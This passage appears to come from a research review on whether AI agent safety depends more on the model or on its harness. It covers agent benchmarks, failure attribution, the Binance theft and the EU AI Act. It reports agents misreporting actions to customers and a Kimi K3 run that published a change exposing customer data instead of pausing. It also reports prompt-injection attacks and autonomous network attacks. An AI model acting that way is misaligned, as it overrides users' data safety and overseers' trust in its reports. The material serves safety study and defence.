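The same calculation for HarnessRisk makes this clearer. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome that occurs with probability p is p(1 − p). With an average attack success rate of 0.435, the total variance is 0.246. The three harness averages (0.552, 0.330 and 0.424) have a variance of 0.0083, so the harness explains

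$$\frac{0.0083}{0.246} \approx 3.4\%$$

of the variation, even though two of the averages are 22 points apart. The harness effect is still larger in HarnessRisk, but 0.5% should be compared with 3.4%, not with 22 points or with the 18.5% calculated earlier from the 12 rates.

The remaining difference probably comes from what each study tested. Gringras's models answered questions, so an unsafe outcome was a bad answer, whereas in HarnessRisk it was an action, such as sending a payment to the wrong recipient or exposing a password. The permissions also differed, as Gringras's ReAct harness offered only a calculator, a search of the prompt and a scratchpad. The models used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. In the other runs, ReAct made a single call to the model, so it worked much like the plain set-up with slightly different instructions.

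HarnessRisk also included an attacker, who put instructions in material the agent had to read. A harness can affect the result by marking such material as untrusted, restricting what the agent may install or controlling what goes into its memory. These measures make no difference when a model answers a multiple-choice question with no hostile text in it. The evidence therefore suggests that the harness has a small average effect when it is simple and the model is only answering questions, and a much larger one when an agent with broad permissions is under attack.

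### Five ways to run a bank assistant

Bai and colleagues compared complete harnesses that differed in many ways at once. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), a preregistered study of a simulated retail bank, was more controlled. Four models handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses, under rules that paraphrased EU law, including the 14-day right to withdraw from a credit agreement. Three of the harnesses were variations on a basic loop in which the model calls one tool at a time.

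The share of cases handled correctly, for all four models together and for two of them, was:

| Harness | All models | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline that looks up the facts first | 90.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Basic tool loop | 88.8% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Loop in which the model must search for the rules | 87.3% | 82.1% | 87.8% |
| Loop with a long customer history | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% |
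| Loop with a reviewer | 92.1% | 93.6% | 89.7% |

The harness made no detectable difference to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while Qwen3.8 Flash Next varied by 11.5 points across harnesses. Qwen ranked first of the four models with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. But the test for an interaction gave a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence that harnesses affect these models differently is only suggestive.

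The reviewer was a separate call to the same model and could block a message or an action before it took effect. It cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases. Failures to take a required action stayed at about 1.5%, although Huyut had predicted that the reviewer would block too many permitted actions. It used about 1.8 times as much input text as the basic loop.

The reviewer didn't help in cases involving the 14-day limit. Models handled these cases correctly 67% of the time with or without the reviewer, probably because it made the same mistakes with dates as the model it was checking.

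In the search harness, some failures came from the search component. Violations occurred in 17.1% of cases where the search never returned the relevant rule, compared with 10.3% where it did. A better search tool might prevent some violations without any change to the model.

Huyut scored the actions the software had carried out, not the conversation. This mattered because in 26% of violations the agent told the customer it hadn't taken the forbidden action. The study covered only mid-sized models with their reasoning mode switched off, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

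### Coding agents with equal ability

An agent can score as safer because it is less capable. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, October 2026), a study of coding agents, addressed this by giving each of its 212 risky tasks a harmless twin. For example, if the risky task was to merge code despite a failed check, the check passed in the twin. A risky task counted towards a system's safety score only if the system completed the harmless twin in all four attempts.

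The study covered 51 pairings of 11 models and five harnesses. The attack success rates for five of the models were:

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.4% | 89.8% | 88.2% | 81.0% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | – | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | – | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |
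| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |

A task counted as successfully attacked if harm occurred in any of four runs, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from HarnessRisk.

In Codex, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed 97.2% of the harmless tasks, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 points, a gap that differences in ability can't explain. Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. GLM-5.3 completed 96.2% of the harmless tasks in both Mini-SWE-agent and Codex, but its attack success rate was 48.6 points higher in Codex.

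Feng and colleagues suggest that a harness's standing instructions may be one reason for such an effect. Codex's instructions require the model to continue until it has fully resolved the request, while those of Mini-SWE-agent and Pi do not. In one Codex run, a user asked the model Kimi K3 to let anyone download internal support files without logging in. The model recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered stopping. It then reasoned that its instructions to work autonomously did not allow it to ask for confirmation, and it published the change. In another run with the same model and harness, the model stopped.

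These instructions clearly influenced that decision, but they don't explain most of the results. Nine models ran in both Codex and Mini-SWE-agent. For every model except GLM-5.3, the rates in the two harnesses were within about 5 points of each other, and three models were safer in Codex. The combination of GLM-5.3 and Codex was unusually dangerous, for reasons the study doesn't identify.

Feng and colleagues also conclude that the choice of harness matters more for stronger models. For the two weakest models, most tasks led to harm in every harness, while for stronger models the same task more often led to harm in one harness but not another. The overall attack success rate, however, varied slightly less for the nine stronger models (about 8 points on average across the three harnesses that every model used) than for the two weakest (about 10 points).

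Chance may explain some of the difference between tasks. If a task leads to harm with probability p in each of two harnesses, the results will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), even though the harnesses are equally safe. That is 50% when p is 0.5 but 9.5% when p is 0.95. Stronger models have more tasks with intermediate values of p, so their results would vary more by chance alone. The finding is a good reason to test strong models in several harnesses, but weak evidence that a harness can improve their overall safety more than that of weaker models.

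The study also switched off some of the harnesses' main protections. Claude Code skipped its permission checks, and Codex ran without approvals or its built-in sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. Every agent still ran in an isolated container. The differences between harnesses therefore come mostly from their prompts, tools and handling of context. Permissions could have a much larger effect.

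### The size of each effect

The published tables from the four studies allow the same comparison that was made for HarnessRisk:

| Study | Average gap between two harnesses, same model | Average gap between two models, same harness |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues (office and account tasks under attack) | 18.7 points | 26.8 points |
| Feng and colleagues (coding, three harnesses) | 5.4 points | 28.3 points |
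| Gringras (safety questions, five models) | 5.1 points | 6.6 points |
| Huyut (banking rules) | 3.0 points | 3.3 points |

The model mattered more on average in every study, but by very different margins. The margin depends partly on which models the researchers chose. Feng and colleagues included a very small model that failed almost every safety test, which widened the gaps between models. Huyut's four models performed similarly, and with only 156 cases per pairing, some of the 3-point gaps are probably chance. (Gringras's figures include the plain call as one of the harnesses and leave out Gemini, which lacked results for one set of questions.)

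Other studies differ on whether the model or the harness affects safety more. Gringras cites a 750-task experiment on agents with physical or simulated bodies, in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model. Huyut cites an experiment on coding agents in which three harnesses had almost identical rates of harmful violations. There is probably no general answer to how much of the risk comes from the model, but a developer can get a useful answer for a particular system by testing the few models and harnesses it might use.

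### One network and three models

In some tests, replacing the model changes the result from certain failure to almost certain success. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on attacks against a simulated company network, the hardest that the institute had built. Unlike its earlier test networks, this one had no route that the designers had deliberately left open. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

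| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help. According to Constantin, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier test networks. The comparison isolates the effect of the model if all three had the same harness and budget.

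The test conditions favoured the attacker. The models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results are good evidence of capability, but they don't show how often the public version would agree to attack a company or how often it would succeed against active defenders.

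The number of runs was also small. A model with a true success rate of 76% would succeed in 11 out of 11 independent runs about 5% of the time. This uncertainty barely affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded.

A newer model can go from never completing an attack to always completing it without being vastly better at each part, because errors accumulate over many steps, as in HuggingGPT. If an attack has 20 independent steps, a model that completes each one 80% of the time finishes the attack about 1% of the time, while one that completes each step 99% of the time finishes it about 82% of the time.

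This is only an illustration, since real agents can retry a step, but it helps explain why tests with a wider range of difficulty show a less abrupt improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category. On another set of tests, which required complete attacks, average success rose from 27% to 59%.

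### What a harness adds to capability

Measured differences between harnesses are usually smaller than these. Huyut cites a 2026 study in which changing the harness altered a model's capability by up to 12 points. On the harmless tasks from Feng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% in OpenCode and 95.3% in Mini-SWE-agent, a difference of 11.8 points. For the other models, the gap between the best and worst harness ranged from 1.4 points for Qwen3.8-27B to 15.6 points for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B.

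Claude Opus 4.8 did best in Mini-SWE-agent, the simplest of the harnesses, which is consistent with the earlier finding that additional components can interfere with one another. But some failures on harmless tasks could be unnecessary refusals, so part of the 11.8-point difference may reflect how often the model refuses rather than how capable it is. The model was also slightly less safe in Mini-SWE-agent, with an attack success rate of 28.7%, compared with 23.7% in OpenCode.

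These gains aren't directly comparable to the change from zero to 11 out of 11 on the simulated network, because most of the models already completed around 90% of the harmless coding tasks, which left little room for a better harness to help. On a task at the limit of a model's ability, a harness that made each step slightly more reliable could raise the overall success rate a lot, for the same reason that a better model can. Running GPT-5.6 Sol against the network in several harnesses would test this.

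All of these figures also compare one working harness with another. Without a harness, even GPT-6 Astra could only write about attacking the network. If the baseline were GPT-5.6 Sol without a harness, the success rate would start at zero and stay there after adding only the harness or upgrading only the model. Only the upgraded model in a harness succeeded, so by this measure the entire success rate is an interaction effect between model and harness.

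## Finding the component that caused a failure

Comparisons of models and harnesses measure averages over many runs. A developer who wants to know which component caused an accident usually has the log of only one run, and averages help only a little. Suppose the language model was at fault in 90 of an assistant's last 100 failures and the search tool in the other 10. When the assistant fails again, it is reasonable to check the model first. But if the log shows that a search returned the wrong customer's file, the 90% hardly matters. A Shapley value has the same limitation, because it divides the risk of a whole system rather than the blame for one event.

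### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause of a single failure by what would have prevented it. Write τ for the log of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace the mistake that component i made at step t with a correct action, and write τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ for the run that would have followed. The mistake is decisive if

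$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Here is how that works for the agent that submits travel expenses:

1. The language model requests the same photo twice.
2. The text-recognition model reads a taxi fare of €18 as €78.
3. The language model puts €78 in the draft claim.
4. The employee approves the draft without looking at the receipts.
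5. The expense software pays €78.

The decisive error is the misreading of the fare in step 2, because it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the overpayment. An auditor working backwards from the payment might stop at the approval, which is the last visible error. A careful approval would also have prevented the overpayment, but it came later. The duplicate request was a mistake too, but correcting it would have changed nothing. The draft wasn't a mistake, given the figure the language model had received.

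In their definition, Zhang and colleagues also adjust the steps after the correction "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make the duplicate request decisive, because every later mistake would be corrected along with it. The definition works only if the later steps change no more than the correction itself would cause them to.

It also assumes that the corrected run has one definite outcome. A language model can give different outputs to the same input, so a correction might reduce failures from nine reruns in ten to three. That is good evidence that the mistake mattered, but a yes-or-no test can't capture a partial reduction.

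Asking what a correction would have changed is a much better way to find the cause of a failure than counting visible faults. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes one planning error that led to four visible defects. A developer who repaired only the four defects would probably see similar ones in the next run.

### Searching failure logs with a language model

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset, Who&When, of 184 failures from 127 systems. In each system, several agents take turns working on a task, such as finding a fact online. Each agent is a language model with its own role and tools. Software generated 126 of the systems. The other, Magentic-One, was built by hand and produced much longer logs.

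Three experts read the logs and labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion. They did not rerun the systems to test what a correction would have changed, so the labels rest on their careful judgment.

The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could find the same agent and step. In the all-at-once strategy, it received the whole log and named both. In the step-by-step strategy, it received one step at a time and stopped at the first that it judged to be a mistake. In binary search, it chose the half of the log that contained the error, then the half of that half, and so on until one step remained. The averages over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task, were:

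| Strategy | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The study's headline results, 53.5% for identifying the agent that caused the failure and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different strategies. The best result for the step was barely better than guessing. Reading the whole log helps the model identify the agent, because it can compare what each agent did, but makes a single step harder to find. A model that reads the log step by step can stop at a harmless mistake before it reaches the decisive one.

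Combining the two strategies correctly identified the agent responsible for the failure in 57.0% of the Magentic-One logs and the step in 12.3%. It used almost nine times as much text as the all-at-once strategy.

The methods did better in aggregate than on individual failures. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures. In 2025, a developer could therefore use them to decide which component to improve first, but not to explain a particular accident.

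### What has improved by late 2026

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave some of the same logs to five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, apparently with the step-by-step strategy. Their results can be set beside GPT-4o's with that strategy:

| | GPT-4o, 2025 study | Five models, October 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
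| Right step, short logs | 15–26% | 43–52% |
| Right step, long logs | 7–9% | 25–39% |
| Right agent, short logs | 26–35% | 57–67% |
| Right agent, long logs | 33–34% | 57–82% |

This is a large improvement, though the best model still missed the decisive step in about half of the short logs and three-fifths of the long ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the samples are small. The percentages imply 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the best result on long logs is 11 out of 28, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 58%. The labelled logs have also been public since 2025, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them.

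Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know why models do badly at this task. They recorded the internal numbers that seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, computed while reading a log. They used these numbers to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores each step by how likely it is to be the decisive error. On short logs, the probes identified the right step 37% to 48% of the time, compared with 11% to 24% for the best prompt for each model. On long logs, the probes were right 18% to 29% of the time, and the prompts 4% to 18%.

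The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap and conclude that the models hold more information about the error than their answers reveal. Their method for using this information, called grafting, finds the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and strengthens their influence on the parts that produce the answer. Grafting raised accuracy on short logs to between 22% and 38%.

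The improvement from grafting is good evidence that some of the information was available to use. The size of the gap is less certain, because the probes learned from labelled logs and the prompted models didn't. A probe could do fairly well by learning patterns in the labels, such as the experts usually choosing an early step or a particular agent. A classifier given only the step number and the agent's name would show how much of the accuracy comes from such patterns. The study also didn't probe any of the large models, which people would be more likely to use for this job.

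Other researchers have tried to make the task easier for the model. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes AgentRx, in which a language model writes down conditions that a correct run should satisfy. The system then tests every step against them and gives the results to a judge. Zheng and colleagues cite DoVer, which tests a suspected cause by intervening in the run, and TraceElephant, which found that models locate errors much better when given the complete record of a run. Developers can act on this last finding immediately by logging more. Huo and colleagues still consider the best models' accuracy modest, especially in runs of 50 to 200 steps, where a wrong decision at step 7 may not become visible until step 50.

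### Two classifications of failures

Even if single failures are hard to explain, a large collection of them might show where systems tend to go wrong. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a classification of failures called MAST from the logs of seven popular multi-agent frameworks. Six experts identified 14 types of failure from 150 logs. Their agreement was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model, whose agreement with the experts was 0.77, then labelled most of the full set of 1,642 logs.

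| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores part of the task's instructions |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent carries on without asking about an ambiguous request |
| Verification | 23.5% | A checker accepts a wrong result |

These shares describe faults that appear in the logs, and those faults are not necessarily decisive errors. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones.

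Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, worked from incidents in real use. Their catalogue, published in October 2026, contains 150 of them. They took 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies' anonymised reports. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and either affect users or trigger an alert to the engineers on duty. The two researchers coded the incidents independently and reached an agreement of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling their differences. They ended up with 23 types of failure in five categories:

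| Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% |
| Generation | 31 | 20.7% |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% |
| Orchestration | 28 | 18.7% |
| Integration | 24 | 16.0% |

In one retrieval incident, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's document index with a new model but left the old model to encode users' questions. The encoded questions no longer matched the index, so the search component returned mostly irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent but wrong answers from them. Nine days passed before a user complained. The decisive error was in the scheduled job, although the language model produced the wrong answers.

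Such quiet failures made up 51% of the incidents, and engineers took 4.2 days on average to notice them, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. Most of the catalogue concerns poor answers and outages, not serious harm. But three of its types are security failures: planted instructions in retrieved text, safeguards bypassed through the context, and tools that gave a user too much access. Each accounts for 4% of the incidents, or 18 in total.

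### How many failures lie at the boundaries

The share of failures that occur between components can look large in both classifications, but it depends on what counts as a boundary failure. MAST classes 32.3% of failures as misalignment between agents. About 13 of those percentage points come from cases in which an agent's action didn't match its own reasoning, which happens inside one agent, so only about 19% of failures occur between agents.

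The share of Paul and Nandy's 150 incidents that count as failures between components depends on the definition. They describe all 23 of their failure types as failures at component boundaries, which makes the share 100%. Only 16% of the incidents, those in the integration category, arose because one component passed data in a form that another couldn't handle properly. In 34%, a failure in one component grew worse as it spread to others.

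The two samples also can't show how common boundary failures are in general. Paul and Nandy excluded incidents without a documented cause, which are probably the hardest to trace, and failures that nobody noticed. They acknowledge that the company reports came from a few organisations and that the open-source ones lean towards two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Because they included only systems with several components, their data can't show whether such systems fail more often than simpler ones.

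MAST's logs come from test tasks and older models, and the share of failures in each category has changed between versions. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 36.9% of failures to misalignment between agents, a figure from an earlier version of MAST with just over 200 logs. The agents in MAST also shared a workspace and a controlling program. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that belong to different owners and keep their own records, and identifies failures with no counterpart in MAST, such as agents never discovering another agent's useful ability. Both classifications are good checklists for an investigator, but their percentages aren't estimates of risk.

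### The theft from Binance

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its own AI tools. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's report, and Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* Vibe Coding, adds some details. The attack went roughly as follows:

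1. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets was looking for an AI coding tool. He clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his job and his colleagues.
2. In September, the attackers offered another engineer interviews at a company that didn't exist. He downloaded a coding test, which contained malware.
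3. On 20 October, they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises transactions. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP, and they then moved on to others.

| Contributor | Contribution | Correction that might have stopped the theft |
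|---|---|---|
| Attackers | The decision to steal, the malware and the false identities | None that Binance could make |
| Staff | Ran untrusted software on computers with access to Binance's systems | Opening the coding test on a separate machine |
| AI tool | Part of the route from one engineer's computer to two more | Blocking requests that reach into colleagues' systems |
| Permissions | Allowed stolen credentials to run a script against the signing service | Approval by a second person on an uninfected computer |

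How much the language model inside the tool contributed depends on how the attackers used the tool, which the word "hijacked" doesn't specify. If they tricked the model into doing something it should have refused, a better model might have stopped them. If they only used access that the tool already had, the choice of model made no difference, and that part of the risk comes from the tool's permissions.

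Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the victim's AI tool was the only new element in the hack (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He listed the other elements as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and said, "None of it required a model." Cybore sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews. But his main advice, to run outside code on a disposable virtual machine, doesn't depend on his product.

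Binance's account also treats the AI tool as one step among several. It differs from Segal's account on what was new, describing the false identity used in the September approach as more advanced than earlier attempts at this kind of deception. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that the report is preliminary and doesn't establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own. Binance is also describing its own failures, so an independent review would be better evidence.

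The engineer was looking for an AI coding tool in June, but the infection came from the advertisement and the tampered installer, which could have infected the computer of someone looking for any other program. Landymore's headline, which blames the theft on employees "vibe coding" (having an AI write their software), therefore makes a weaker claim than either account.

The June download is probably not the cause under the rule of the earliest decisive error, because engineers often list their jobs on recruitment sites, where the attackers could have identified the wallet team without it. The next candidate is the coding test in September. This particular attack would probably have failed if the engineer had run the test on a separate machine.

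The attackers could then have approached someone else, however. The definition of a decisive error holds everything fixed except the correction and its effects, which is reasonable for a misread taxi fare but not for people who spent five months looking for a way in. Binance told reporters that it had stopped 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea in 2026, the country the FBI blames for the theft. (North Korea denies it.) If each attempt had a 2% chance of fooling somebody, the chance of at least one success in 57 independent attempts would be

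$$1 - 0.98^{57} \approx 68\%$$

The 2% is invented, but it shows why correcting one employee's mistake removes less risk than someone reading the log would expect. Narrower permissions would also have limited the damage from the other attempts.

Blaming staff can also discourage them from reporting problems. Segal notes that an engineer who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but he recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who makes such a report.

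### When several corrections would have worked

In the taxi example, correcting either mistake would have prevented the whole €60 overpayment, so the log provides no basis for choosing between them. Assigning the full amount to each mistake counts the loss twice, as with marginal contributions. Choosing the earliest mistake gives a single answer, but only by convention, as an equal split would.

The opposite problem occurs when either of two mistakes was enough to cause the harm. For example, an assistant and a bug in its mail software might both expose the same file to the same person. Correcting only one mistake would not have prevented the leak, so neither is decisive and, by the definition, neither caused the leak, even though both components failed.

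The earliest-error rule also understates how much checkers contribute to failures. A checker can miss another component's mistake only after that mistake has happened, so whenever correcting the original mistake would have prevented the failure, the rule attributes the failure to the other component. Suppose that of 100 overpayments, 40 began with a misread receipt, 35 with a wrong exchange rate and 25 with a duplicate claim, and that a careful approval would have stopped all of them. The rule would attribute none of them to the approval step. A developer who followed it would start by fixing the text-recognition model, which would prevent at most 40 of the overpayments.

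To prevent failures, it's therefore more useful to list every correction that would have worked in each one, then count how many failures each correction would have stopped. This count doesn't settle who was to blame, which also depends on what each person could have foreseen and had agreed to do. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*, reports that Binance has rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. Those repairs close the route these attackers took, but whether they would stop the next attack depends more on what the AI tool and the remaining credentials are still permitted to do.

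## Who should test the system and answer for its risks

Binance could restrict its own AI tool and withdraw its own engineers' credentials. Many compound systems are harder to repair because the model, the tools and the harness come from different companies, none of which can see the whole finished product. Someone still has to test that product and answer for the harm it does, and people disagree about how much of this work belongs to the company that trained the model.

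### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies how and where people will use a model. Their main example is a phishing email, which may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, just as an ordinary work email might. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model never receives. The only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write any emails.

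Suppose a model receives a million requests for such emails, 1,000 of them from criminals, and nothing in the text distinguishes these from the rest. If the model refuses 90% of the criminals' requests, it will also refuse about 90% of the legitimate ones, or about 899,100. More training can't improve this trade-off, because the requests don't contain the necessary information.

A similar problem arises in biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, where attackers use a model's output. They also favour monitoring customers' accounts, because hundreds of requests reveal more about a person's intentions than a single request does.

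Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They also make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects to the blanket claim that safety is not a property of models. Some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and choosing between them takes skill and careful thought.

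One reason to put a safeguard in the model is that many systems use the same model. If developers build 10,000 products on one model and add a good filter against requests for nerve agents to 95% of them, 500 products lack a good filter, and an attacker needs only one of those products. Training the model to refuse such requests gives all 10,000 products some protection, although a harness can weaken it.

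Missing context is also less of a problem for agents than it was for the chatbots of 2024. An agent that writes the phishing email, builds the fake login page and sends the link has all the malicious content in its context, so its model has grounds to refuse. A careful attacker can still divide the work among several models or conversations. The dispute is therefore largely about how often a model has enough information to recognise harm, which varies with the system and the attacker.

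### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use engineering terms for the two positions. Upstream safety concerns a model's general abilities, such as whether it could explain how to make a bomb or evade human control. Downstream safety concerns a product in a particular setting. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it uses with frail people. In a factory, the most important protection for the same robot may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

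Engineers sometimes analyse a part before they know what system it will go into. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues found this kind of analysis difficult even for an electric motor, because it has to cover every possible arrangement. A car might have one motor per wheel, one for each front wheel and one on the rear axle, or motors only at the back. A language model would be harder to analyse this way because it has far more possible uses than a motor.

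Upstream tests therefore can't show that a product is safe, but they can reveal a dangerous ability before release. Google DeepMind, for instance, defines levels of capability at which a model may need additional safeguards. McDermid and colleagues point out that such an ability isn't a hazard in the traditional sense, because it doesn't necessarily lead to harm. A model that could acquire computing power for itself might use it to produce pictures of cats or search for signs of cancer.

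These arguments suggest a rough division of the work:

| Risk | Who is best placed to test or prevent it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content that is harmful in any setting | Model supplier | The setting makes no difference |
| A new ability, such as carrying out a complete cyberattack | Model supplier and outside testers | The tests have to come before release |
| Wrong or unapproved actions by one product | The company that assembles the product | The risk depends on its tools and permissions |
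| A suspicious pattern of requests | The company that hosts the model | It has the customer's history |
| Harmful use of ordinary-looking output | Email providers and others who receive it | The harmful part is outside the model's input |

The second row lists outside testers because developers have a conflict of interest. If a developer discovers that its model can explain something dangerous, it can train the model to refuse. But if it builds the strongest possible hacking system around the model and the system works, it may have no way to stop others from doing the same. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the developer is therefore better off not knowing whether such a system would work, so third parties should lead these tests.

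### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar division. As Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the Act has no legal category for agents. When a company builds an agent on another company's model, the Act applies separately to the general-purpose model and to the AI system that contains it.

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its provider must supply technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and make available a summary of the training data. Models with "systemic risk" include those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission can add other models to this category, and its AI Office has confirmed that a model's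 autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that decision.

The duties under the Act depend on how a system is used. An agent that summarises meetings has to meet only transparency rules. If the same software ranks job applicants, it counts as high-risk. Its provider must then manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, providers assess for themselves whether they meet these requirements.

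The Act as adopted applied these duties from August 2026. In March 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both backed a delay to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A company that builds an agent on another company's model must obtain the supplier's documentation and account for the model's known limitations. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the company's duty to manage risk extends beyond what the supplier has disclosed.

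Companies can also take on new duties by changing what they bought. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a company becomes a model provider if it retrains a model with more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. A customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use.

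### A recruitment agent with four parties

In a hypothetical case, company A supplies a language model, and company B runs an online service that confirms university degrees. Company C, the integrator, connects the two in an agent that ranks job applicants, and company D uses the agent to hire staff.

B later changes its service to return "not confirmed" instead of "no data" when it has no record of a degree. The language model counts this against the applicant, so people with foreign degrees fall in the ranking. D's recruiter approves a shortlist that looks reasonable.

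| Party | Contribution to the harm | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A, model supplier | The model misread an ambiguous reply | Must document the model, and evaluate it if it has systemic risk |
| B, tool supplier | Changed the reply without warning | Almost no duties of its own |
| C, integrator | Never tested how the agent handles missing records | Provider of a high-risk system, with the most duties |
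| D, employer | Approved the list without looking at who was missing | Deployer, with a separate set of duties |

It makes sense for C to have the most duties, because it can test the model and the degree service together. But B could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, by sending its customers a short notice. Legal scholars call such a party the least-cost avoider, and many argue that the law should place responsibility on it.

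The Act applies to B only indirectly. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers, and C could use its agreement with B to demand notice of changes. But C and B would have no contract if the agent found B's service in a public registry while running. Nannini and colleagues found nothing in the draft standards or official guidance that fills this gap.

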